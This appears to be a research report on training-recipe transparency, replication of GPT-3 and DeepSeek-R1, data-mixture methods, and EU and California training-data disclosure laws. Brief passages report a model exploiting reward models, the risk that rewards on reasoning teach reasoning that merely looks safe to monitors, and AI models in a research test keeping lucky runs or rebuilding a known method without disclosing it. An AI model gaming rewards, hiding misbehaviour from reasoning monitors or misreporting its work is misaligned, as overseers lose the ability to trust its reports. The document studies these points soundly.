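| Reward | What it scores | How |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Final answer or program | A rule checks the answer, or a computer runs tests |
| Format | Layout of the response | A rule checks that the reasoning is in its own marked section |
| Language | Reasoning | Share of words in the intended language |
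| Helpfulness | Final summary only | A model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared |
| Harmlessness | Reasoning and summary | A model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe |

The last two rows matter to anyone who plans to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. DeepSeek applied the helpfulness reward only to the final answer, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but the harmlessness reward scored the reasoning directly. That may have made the model safer or only taught it to write reasoning that looks safe. Even a reward that scores only the final answer can influence the reasoning, since the same parameters produce both. An auditor who didn't know how these rewards were applied could put too much trust in reasoning that shows no misbehaviour.

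Two other details in the paper are useful in the same way. DeepSeek had people rewrite examples of reasoning in a conversational, first-person style, and warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. It also used the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them in longer runs.

For each reward, an auditor needs to know what text it applied to, who or what scored that text, what earned a high score, and when in training the developer used it. The developer can explain this in a page or two. The developer's training code would be far more useful to a competitor than this description, because it would show how to keep thousands of chips busy while a model makes millions of attempts. The code may also tell the auditor too little, since a line that calls a grading model doesn't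 show which answers that model scores highly. Auditors could still inspect the code and training logs in confidence to confirm that the description is true.

Sometimes the description of a reward is the secret, as it would have been for R1 before DeepSeek published it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how teams within a company can handle this. A researcher who knows the recipe summarises how it behaves, leaving out the techniques, and shares the summary through a logged channel. A developer could do the same for an auditor, for example by stating that a new grader read the model's reasoning and penalised certain content, without explaining how the grader was built.

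## How far published details have sped up replication

Publishing a method may save a developer's competitors time, but the effect is hard to measure because they are also buying chips, hiring people and studying one another's products at the same time. Most estimates of how much a single detail helped therefore rest on judgement. The evidence is firmer in a few cases where a team tried to match a known model or method and left a record of the attempt.

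### GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper of May 2020 came close to being instructions for building the model. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Rethink Priorities' summary of Ben Cottier's case studies of nine such models, reports that 23 months still passed before Meta shared the weights of OPT-175B, which matched GPT-3. Meta gave the full weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months of the paper, but did not announce it for another year.

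Meta built OPT-175B as a deliberate copy of GPT-3, so the two projects are a fair comparison. Cottier estimated what each one took, with 90 per cent intervals for the costs:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
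| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Duration | 92 days | 78 days |

Meta's total cost was about an eighth of OpenAI's. In *The replication and emulation of GPT-3*, Cottier (2022) credits cheaper computing, published information and open-source software. Published information probably accounts for the smaller part of the drop. OpenAI spent about three times the cost of its final training run on experiments and mistakes, and Meta spent about two and a half times the cost of its own. If the GPT-3 paper had let Meta skip most of its experiments, Meta's multiple should have been much lower than OpenAI's. The uncertainty intervals are too wide to support a firmer conclusion.

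Cottier also estimated the effect of what OpenAI left out. He thought GPT-3's training code would have saved Meta about two weeks and the volunteers at EleutherAI about two months (with a range of one to six months). EleutherAI would have saved more time because it had fewer experienced engineers, most of them working part time. The lack of a large dataset, and of code to prepare one, set EleutherAI back roughly another four weeks. Cottier was 90 per cent confident that publishing training code a year or more late saved the leading developers, which had their own code, no more than a month.

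Even with all of these details, EleutherAI could not have matched GPT-3, because it lacked the chips to train a model that large. Its model had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) identifies access to computation as the main obstacle for everyone who tried, followed by expertise.

The 23 months it took to copy GPT-3 overstate the difficulty, because most capable teams were not trying to copy it. They changed the design to suit their own research and kept the results private. Publication still had some effect on them. Cottier judged that DeepMind's delay in announcing Gopher probably slowed other developers significantly, partly because the Gopher paper had more lessons about training large models.

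### DeepSeek-R1

Researchers responded much faster to DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek released the model's weights and a paper on 20 January 2025. The first version of the paper gave the reward rules and the GRPO formula but not the training data, the code or most of the settings.

Four days later Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, announced that a small team had reproduced the central effect for less than $30. Its 3-billion-parameter model learned through reinforcement learning to check and revise its own work, but only on one kind of arithmetic puzzle.

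Two larger attempts show more precisely what the paper contributed. DeepSeek had reported that reinforcement learning alone brought Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to 47 per cent on the 2024 mathematics competition used to test R1. In March 2025 a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University brought the same model to 50 per cent. Its first attempt, with GRPO in its basic form, reached only 30 per cent, and the team had to work out the remaining improvements itself. The largest improvement, discarding questions that the model always answered correctly or always got wrong, added eight points. At about the same time, a team from StepFun and Tsinghua reached 48 per cent in about a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, using the older PPO instead of GRPO.

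The StepFun result suggests that something else in the paper was more useful than the formula. Both teams relied on the paper's finding about automatically checked answers, and both had a published score to aim at.

These teams worked on models a twentieth of R1's size or smaller, mostly on mathematics, and none reproduced R1 itself. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a project in January 2025 to rebuild the missing data and code. By May it had matched one of the small models DeepSeek released alongside R1. It did this by training on R1's answers, without repeating the reinforcement learning that produced them.

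Open weights also explain much of the speed, and the R1 paper would have helped far fewer people without a good free base model. DeepSeek later reported that turning its V3 model into R1 cost $294,000, about a twentieth of what it reported for V3 itself. Anyone could download V3 or Qwen2.5-32B and start from there, whereas a team copying GPT-3 in 2020 had to pay for all of pre-training.

OpenAI published very little about how it trained o1, but several companies released their own reasoning models within months, some using several times less computation, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI speculatively estimates that o1 took ten times as much computation as DeepSeek's R1. It also cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months from limited public information. Epoch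 AI compares this with the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has shown that something is possible, others put serious effort into it. Releasing a product shows that it is possible, even if the developer leaves details out of the paper.

### A test with AI researchers

Nobody knows how long the teams that worked from the R1 paper would have taken without it. Epoch AI has come closer to a controlled comparison by using AI models as the researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which a model must invent a post-training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method was self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access and a strong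 existing method to beat.

Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times. Even that seems to have come from Sol's existing knowledge of earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, so Epoch AI had to remove the gains due to luck before scoring the work.

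The training data of two newer models probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in the test by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without mentioning it in its write-up. Claude Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments had poor results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper. No model matched the original result in any of these conditions.

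A published idea therefore helped, but it did not supply the method. The ByteDance team likewise started from a correct formula for GRPO and was still 17 points short. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, not just thinking of them, remains a bottleneck.

The experiment can't measure how much the idea alone helped. Astra and Fable 5.1 are better models than their predecessors, so their results reflect both what they remembered and how skilled they are. Fable 5 with and without the paper is a cleaner comparison, but it covers only one model and one method, and a good human engineer might have used the paper successfully where Fable 5 did not. SDPO was also a modest improvement to a familiar procedure. Publishing a method that was harder to think of and easier to apply would speed up replication more.

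The balance may also change as AI models get better at research. Secrecy will protect methods like SDPO for less time if models can rediscover them in a few thousand GPU-hours. If models become reliable at implementing papers before they can do that, each published paper will help more people, including teams with few engineers. Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast, but their results suggest that neither has happened yet.

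### The experiments a follower can skip

A competitor that copies a method also avoids paying for the search that found it. Companies rarely reveal how much they spend on this, but two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending on research computing when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared those sums with the estimated cost of the final runs behind each company's released models, and set them beside an earlier estimate for OpenAI. The last column below follows from their figures.

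| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Other research computing per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The rest of OpenAI's research spending pays for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu reason that a leader has to test many plausible directions, while a company that is behind can see which ones worked and spend more of its money on final runs. If a follower could avoid all of that other research spending, it would need only about a tenth of OpenAI's budget.

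The evidence for such large savings is weak. MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai spent nearly as large a share on other research as OpenAI did. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share for final runs drops to about 12 per cent, the same as Z.ai's, though that figure is somewhat too low because the research spending still includes work on Hailuo. Denain and Wu call the results inconclusive. They also measured spending rather than computation, and experiments usually leave chips idle for more of the time than final runs do.

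Both followers evidently still had to run many experiments. Some of that spending probably went to original work, since both companies want to improve on what they copy. Some was unavoidable because a method that works on one company's data and chips needs testing on another's. And some may have gone to repeating experiments that had already failed elsewhere, which published recipes do little to prevent.

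Suppose a leader tests ten changes to its training method at $10 million each, and two of them work. A paper on the finished model describes only those two. A follower that wants to improve on the model will find the other eight as promising as the leader did, and would spend $80 million to learn that they fail. A paragraph listing the failures could save most of that money. The final hyperparameters would save the same follower much less, about $8 million on a project that spends $100 million on computing, based on Cottier's estimate of 8 per cent.

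DeepSeek briefly reported in its R1 paper that two methods had not worked well at scale. One was scoring each step of the reasoning separately, and the other was searching through a branching tree of possible next steps, as chess programs do. Before R1, many researchers had guessed that o1 depended on one of these methods. DeepSeek added that others might still succeed with them. The main limit on the value of any negative result is that an approach can fail because of a bug, a weak base model or too little computation, so a lab that believes the report may abandon something that would have worked.

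Failed experiments are therefore among the more sensitive things a developer could publish, and outsiders seldom ask for them. The Transparency Index covers how much computation a company used, including for experiments, but not what the experiments found.

### Reading, hiring and copying answers

A trailing AI developer can learn from a leading one by reading what it publishes, hiring its staff or training on its model's answers. If the leading developer stops publishing, it restricts only the first of these.

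Hiring can spread details that papers omit, because researchers who change employers remember which experiments failed and roughly why, even if they take no documents. The leading companies are better placed to gain knowledge this way, since they can pay more. Epoch AI puts typical pay for junior research scientists at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and at $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. People move in both directions, however. OpenAI and DeepSeek can also read each other's papers equally easily, which is one reason Epoch AI doubts that copying methods does much to close a tenfold gap in computation.

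Training on another model's answers helps followers more clearly. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B on answers from R1, and the resulting model scored 72.6 per cent on the mathematics competition. The same base model had scored between 47 and 50 per cent after reinforcement learning, the method used to train R1. Training on answers also took less skill. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens of answers can be enough, compared with the trillions used in pre-training.

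Companies may already be training on the answers of other companies' models on a large scale without permission. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of training on Claude's answers, and says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges. Epoch AI estimates those exchanges could have contained 100 billion tokens.

The method works less well for smaller models. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored only 28.9 per cent after training on R1's answers. Models trained this way may also do well on popular tests but worse on other tasks, especially those that require recalling many facts. A company that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to run its own reinforcement learning. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that training on a leading model's answers makes up for having several times less computation, but not ten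 times less.

Shortages of that size are common. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure has since reached nearly $10 billion in a single quarter. This is consistent with Mertens and colleagues' finding that computation explains most of the progress at the frontier.

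Followers have nonetheless stayed fairly close while leaders have published less and less. In October 2026 the best open-weight model scored about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Outside researchers waited 23 months for the weights of a model equal to GPT-3, whose recipe OpenAI had largely published. The two gaps are not directly comparable, because matching a test score is easier than rebuilding a model, and far more companies now own large clusters. But if followers had depended mainly on published recipes, the gap should have widened after 2023, when OpenAI stopped publishing them.

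## The training data mixture as know-how

Developers that describe the rest of a training recipe often withhold some details about the data. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives the architecture, learning rates and batch size of a reasoning model with 35 billion active parameters, and the percentage of each broad kind of text. But Microsoft withheld the full list of datasets and suppliers for "privacy, legal, safety, and competitive reasons". Companies in the Transparency Index also scored worst on disclosing the properties of their training data.

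A full account of the training data could let a rival skip experiments on which text improves a model and follow the directions for producing that text. Published experiments suggest that the directions are usually more useful.

### From a web crawl to training text

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, published the data, code and weights of its Olmo 3 models in late 2025. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team filtered 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Simple filters removed spam, adult sites, pages of unsuitable length and non-English text, which left 38.8 billion documents. Deleting exact copies reduced these to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies left 9.8 billion, less than 4 per cent of the original number. The team then removed passages that recurred across pages, such as headers and footers.

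Next, the team sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality grades, and decided how much of each group to use. It repeated the best pages up to seven times and dropped the worst. In smaller tests, this had worked better than using the best quarter of the pages once each.

Many developers add synthetic data. Ettinger and colleagues had models turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions and write 100 variations on each of 7,500 mathematics problems. Microsoft used no synthetic text in pre-training and tried to remove such text from the pages it collected.

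Developers also change the mixture late in training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that in this stage, called mid-training, the model reads a smaller, higher-quality selection while the learning rate falls. For Olmo 3, the selection was 100 billion tokens, more than half of them synthetic. When the team tested a selection without mathematics, code or examples of reasoning, the model scored 27.5 on mathematics instead of 57.3, and did no better on general questions. Including that material doubled the mathematics score, but percentages for the whole of training would barely show it, because the 100 billion tokens were under 2 per cent of everything the model read.

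### Three published mixtures

Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) gives Llama 3's data mixture, and the table compares that mixture with the pre-training mixtures of the two newer models.

| | Llama 3 | Olmo 3 | MAI-Thinking-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 50% | 90% | 23% |
| Mathematics, science and reasoning | 25% | 3% | 21% |
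| Code | 17% | 7% | 55% |
| Other languages | 8% | None listed | 2% |
| Total tokens | 15 trillion | 5.9 trillion | 30 trillion |

The categories don't match exactly. The Allen Institute sorted its text mostly by source, so a science article on an ordinary web page counts as general text. Even so, the mixtures differ far too much for a rival to treat any as the right one.

A mixture also depends on how much text a developer has. Microsoft had 7.4 trillion unique tokens of code, used each about twice, and allowed no dataset to repeat more than eight times. The Allen Institute's collection had 137 billion tokens of code. A rival using that collection would have to repeat the code about 120 times to match Microsoft's percentage of code in a training run of the same length.

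### How developers choose the proportions

Developers commonly test a single data source by mixing it half and half with text they already trust, training a model briefly and comparing the scores. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this method, and Microsoft and the Allen Institute use versions of it. For mathematics, Ettinger and colleagues ran 80 such tests on 25 sources and kept five. If each test trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, all 80 would cost about $54,000 at the speed and rental price DeepSeek reported for V3. A rival could save most of that money by reading which sources were kept.

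Testing sources one at a time does not show how they work together. Developers therefore train many small "proxy" models on different mixtures, fit a rule to the results and use it to pick a mixture for the large model. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, showed that performance follows the proportions predictably. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, the study behind Olmo 3's mixture, adapted their rule:

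Error on a task = c + exp(a<sub>1</sub>p<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + … + a<sub>m</sub>p<sub>m</sub>)

Each p is the share of one kind of text, and each a measures how that kind affects the task. The more negative a is, the more the text helps. The constant c is the error that no mixture removes. For a single task, the predicted error is always lowest when the mixture contains only the most helpful kind of text. Developers arrive at a balanced mixture because they average the predictions over many tasks and limit how often text is repeated.

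The best data mixture depends on the tasks a developer chooses. Microsoft gave code half the weight in its target, which helps to explain why code makes up 55 per cent of its mixture. A rival that copied the percentages would also copy Microsoft's priorities.

### What a better mixture gains and what the search costs

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) trained a small model normally, then trained a second one while raising the share of any kind of text that it predicted worse than the first did. For The Pile, a public collection with 22 parts, this method raised the share of general web pages from 11 to 61 per cent. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the new mixture scored 6.5 percentage points higher than one trained on the original, and it matched that model's final accuracy in 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Finding the mixture took 8 per cent as much computation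 as training the large model.

*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used a tenth of that computation to find a mixture, by training 512 tiny proxy models. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture averaged 47.3 across 14 tests, compared with 45.1 for one trained on a mixture that people had chosen. The search took about 2 per cent of the computation needed to train that 1-billion-parameter model. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) later did better with a quarter as many proxy models by letting the mixture change during training.

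Chen and colleagues reported the largest saving, with a mixture that reached the same performance in about a third of the training steps needed when they used each kind of text in proportion to the amount available. They recommend at least three proxy models for each kind of text, plus three more. For their final set of 64 kinds, that makes 195 models, each with 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens. Training them all would take about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, or a ten-thousandth of the computation used to pre-train the larger Olmo 3 model. This would cost less than $200 at DeepSeek's speed and price. Small models use chips less efficiently and scoring them costs extra, but the search would still be cheap.

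A good mixture can thus have the same effect as multiplying compute by two or three, but publishing it may only spare a rival the search. A rival would gain the full multiplier only if it would otherwise have used a poor mixture, and few serious developers would. The comparisons also overstate the benefit of the methods, because the starting mixtures were weak. In Liu and colleagues' tests, training on the web pages alone, with no search, scored 46.8 and achieved about three-quarters of the gain. Xie and colleagues found a smaller effect on a collection with only eight parts.

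### When small experiments mislead

These cheap searches rely on the assumption that the best mixture for a small model is also the best for a large one. Liu and colleagues found that tiny models could predict the ranking of mixtures for a 1-billion-parameter model almost perfectly. But *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that tiny models' predictions become inaccurate when developers also want the large model to be good at mathematics and code. Many companies instead run larger experiments, which many research institutes can't afford.

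Microsoft AI found an exception to the assumption. In small models, a mixture rich in science did better on a science test than one that was about half code. Microsoft then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, for about 20 trillion tokens. On the same test, the science mixture led at first, but the code mixture overtook it midway through training. Microsoft suspected that the cause was two sources with good science content but too little variety. They made up 11.8 per cent of the science mixture and 0.3 per cent of the code mixture.

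The two large runs took about 5.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, nearly 90% of the compute used in the main pre-training run for MAI-Thinking-1. At DeepSeek's speed and price, they would have cost about $9 million. Rivals can now read the general lesson for free, though Microsoft did not name the two sources.

Repetition is another reason small tests mislead. A short run may use a small, excellent source once, while the full run uses it many times and gains less from each pass. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) tests shrinking the source in the small run so that it repeats as often as it will in the full run. Microsoft also shrinks sources this way in its small runs.

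Microsoft still trained several thousand models with between 760 million and 4 billion active parameters to choose its mixture. If there were 3,000, all of the smallest size and each trained on 100 tokens per active parameter, they would have used about a sixth as much computation as the main run. A proven mixture could save a developer that searches at this scale millions of dollars, but only if the developer's text resembled Microsoft's. Chen and colleagues had to recalculate their mixture whenever they added or revised a dataset, although reusing part of the old mixture cut the number of proxy models by 74 per cent.

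### How much each level of detail gives away

A developer can describe its data in anything from a sentence to a full release.

| What the developer publishes | Example | What a rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of source | GPT-6 Astra | Almost nothing, because developers use similar kinds |
| Broad percentages | Llama 3 | A rough starting point for its own search |
| Percentages with token counts and repetitions | MAI-Thinking-1 | A better starting point, if it has similar text |
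| Filter code, quality thresholds and prompts for synthetic data | SwallowMath and SwallowCode | Directions for rebuilding the data |
| The data itself | Olmo 3 | Text that is ready for training |

Replication is significantly easier when a developer publishes its filter code and prompts. For example, researchers made two datasets, SwallowMath and SwallowCode, by having Meta's Llama models rewrite public web pages and code. Llama's licence restricted the use of the results, so Ettinger and colleagues at the Allen Institute followed the published procedures with Alibaba's Qwen3 instead.

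Their version of the mathematics data raised scores on a standard test by 18.5 points, compared with 16.0 for the original. Their version of the code data added only 5.0 points on a programming test, compared with 10.3 for the original, though the gain rose to 13.5 when they used two and a half times as much of it. A capable team therefore got most of what it wanted by following the procedures, without any of the original data. The procedures would have helped much less if the underlying web pages and code had been private.

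Publishing the finished data saves a rival the remaining work, but it also lets outsiders check the data for benchmark questions, which they can't do with percentages alone. Ettinger and colleagues searched their mid-training data this way and found complete test sets inside existing public datasets. Removing them lowered the model's scores on some benchmarks. A developer could allow this kind of search without publishing the data by giving an auditor access in confidence.

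Anyone can download Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion training tokens, so publishing another general web dataset of similar quality would help rivals little. The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model came close to the performance of Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size with about a sixth of the training tokens, which fits Buck's doubt that companies have many valuable secrets. But neither is a frontier model, so we can't tell from their results how much better the leading companies' data is.

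Microsoft bought datasets under confidential agreements, built its own web crawler and commissioned private tests to guide its choice of mixture. Even with the percentages and filter code, a rival would have to negotiate its own licences and write or buy its own tests.

A rival would also need a good model to write the synthetic data. The Allen Institute used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which any customer could pay to use, to produce examples of reasoning about mathematics and code. In a short test, adding these examples raised scores by about 14 points on mathematics and by 14 and 20 points on two programming tests. If a leading developer generates its data with a model it has not released, a rival that obtains the prompts would have to run them on another model, probably a weaker one.

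## Public summaries of training data

The European Union and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, partly to help people such as a novelist who wants to know whether a company trained its model on a particular book. Both laws require descriptions of whole datasets, which seldom include that information. The novelist needs a yes or no about one work, not the data mixture or filter thresholds, and a rival would learn almost nothing from the answer.

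### Who needs to know what

Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI*, a 2023 memo, matched several legal rights with the facts people need to use them. Europeans can ask a company to delete personal information about them, but first they have to learn that the company holds it. European copyright law lets developers copy public web pages for data mining unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form. An owner who has opted out needs to see whether the developer complied. Researchers who investigate discrimination need to know how the developer chose its data, and anyone who relies on a test score needs to know whether the test questions were in the training data.

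*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes documentation, which describes the data, from access, which lets people examine it. Current laws mostly require documentation, but several of their goals require access, a mismatch that Shen and colleagues call the specification gap. For example, nearly every web crawl contains personal information, so a developer that discloses this does not help people find out whether their own address is in the data. The least revealing kind of access is a membership query, in which someone submits a document and learns whether it was in the training data.

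A developer can let people check whether a passage is in its training data without releasing the data. Hugging Face describes a search tool for ROOTS, the text used to train the open model BLOOM, that shows matching passages with sensitive details blacked out. Another tool checks whether a piece of code appears in a public training set. Such tools work best for long, distinctive passages, because a short phrase may occur on thousands of unrelated pages. A rival could also submit pages from many sites to work out which sites the developer had used, so the operator would have to limit queries.

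### The European form

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained on. This also applies to models that anyone can download for free. In July 2025 the European Commission published the form that developers must fill in.

| Part of the form | What developers must state | What they may keep back |
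|---|---|---|
| Model and size | Company, model version and release date; kinds of media; amount of each, in one of three ranges | Exact amounts |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, meaning those above 3% of the public data in one medium; a description of the rest | Each one's share of training |
| Private datasets | Whether they licensed data from rights holders, and in which media; names of other private datasets if these are already publicly known | Names of licensors, and prices |
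| Web crawling | Names of crawlers, period of collection and kinds of site; the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | Individual pages and all other domains |
| User data | Whether they used any, and from which services | Amounts |
| Synthetic data | Whether they used any, and which models on the market wrote it | Prompts |
| Processing | Measures to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Details of the filters |

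The Commission designed these fields to protect trade secrets, and the ranges are wide. For text, they are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Olmo 3, with 5.9 trillion tokens, falls in the same range as a model trained on nearly 6,000 times fewer tokens. DeepSeek-V3, with 14.8 trillion, and MAI-Thinking-1, with 30 trillion, are both in the top range. These ranges are too wide for a rival to use in the equation that links computation, parameters and tokens.

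The list of domains is the most specific field, but it favours large sites. If a crawler collected text from 20 million domains, the developer would name 2 million of them, and the owners of the other 18 million would not learn from the list that their sites were used. Smaller companies may name only 5 per cent of domains or 1,000, whichever is lower. A domain name also identifies the site that held a copy, which may have no connection with the person who made the work. An illustration that someone posted on a social network would be listed under the network's domain.

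Developers have had to publish summaries for new models since 2 August 2025, and have until August 2027 for older ones. For the first year the Commission could not punish companies that ignored this duty. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months into enforcement, it does not appear to have fined anyone over a summary.

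Many companies put off publishing a summary during that first year. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by the European think tank Open Future, reported that OpenAI had released GPT-5, Google Gemini 3 and Mistral its 3-series models with only a short passage in place of a meaningful summary. OpenAI's passage for GPT-5 mentioned public internet data, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers. All three companies had signed the EU's code of practice, which committed them to publishing the summary.

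Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found the same in March. With Mozilla's support, they had developed a framework for grading summaries, based on software quality management methods. Developers can use it to fill in the form, and officials to judge whether a developer has given enough detail in good faith. Of the five summaries they graded, mostly from open-source developers, only Microsoft's for its Phi model failed. Hugging Face's for SmolLM passed, and Swiss AI's for Apertus got top marks throughout. The researchers found no summaries from the leading developers to grade.

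Blankvoort and colleagues conclude that well-funded laboratories could do what small teams have done. They are surely right about the work involved, but the legal risks differ. The Swiss consortium publishes its training data anyway, so the summary created no new risk for it, while a company facing copyright lawsuits might be giving evidence to its opponents. At least one leading company, OpenAI, has since stopped holding out and filed the form for GPT-6 Astra.

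### California's twelve topics

California's Assembly Bill 2013, or AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that developers have offered to Californians since 2022, including free ones. It also applies to companies that fine-tune somebody else's model, as Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026) point out in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*. Each company must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), on a blog by law professors, reprints the twelve required topics from a court ruling. They call for four kinds of answer:

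| Kind of answer | Topics |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | Whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent; whether the developer bought or licensed them; whether they include personal information; whether they include aggregate consumer information; whether the developer used synthetic data |
| Yes or no, with a reason | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose |
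| Description | Sources or owners; how the data serve the system's purpose; types of data point |
| Number or date | Number of data points, in general ranges; period of collection; dates of first use |

California's lawmakers did not define "data point", so a developer could count tokens, web pages or whole books, and the totals for the same collection could differ by a factor of thousands. They also made no exception for trade secrets, exempting only systems used in security, aircraft operation and national defence. The law requires a "high-level" summary, and the vagueness of that term gives developers most of their protection.

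*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how OpenAI used that latitude in its Californian summary, which groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources and dates the start of collection to around 2018. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so to enforce it the state would probably have to sue a developer under its Unfair Competition Law.

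### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued to block AB 2013 three days before it took effect. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company claims that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. For legal data, it says, most developers might use the courts' own websites, but one might also use the Government Publishing Office or assemble a private collection of briefs. xAI argues that competitors that learned of such a source would immediately try to acquire it.

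xAI argues that forcing it to publish these facts without compensation takes its property, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It adds that the law compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow. In its view, consumers want to know how well a model performs, and only competitors have the expertise to use facts about datasets.

The trade-secret claim about sources is the most convincing, because a rival could approach an unusual supplier as soon as it learned the name. The claim about size is weak, since AB 2013 accepts ranges and a total does not show a rival which data it lacks. Developers have to state only whether and why they cleaned the data. Knowing how they cleaned it would help rivals much more. The Allen Institute, for example, rebuilt SwallowMath from published procedures.

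On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law during the case. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between products. A state that regulates such speech must show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" that no customer could learn anything useful from the summaries, and suggested that someone might want to know whether a model had trained on certain medical data. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. But he also saw a distinct possibility that xAI would win its free-speech claim once both sides had produced evidence.

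The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. California wants a more lenient test than Bernal's, because it regards the summaries as plain facts about a product. Its lawyers say xAI has not identified any secret it would have to publish. xAI answers that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

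The judges' reasoning may matter more than who wins. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling on free speech could endanger other disclosure laws, including the AI safety laws SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably have little effect beyond AB 2013. LawAI, a legal research institute, doubts one of the free-speech arguments, that exempting security and defence systems discriminates between viewpoints.

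xAI has already posted a summary that names broad groups of data and, by its own account, reveals no trade secrets. If California accepts that summary, xAI loses nothing and the public learns very little. If the state insists on the names of suppliers, the public learns more and xAI's property claim becomes much stronger. The Commission avoided this conflict by letting developers withhold the names of their licensors.

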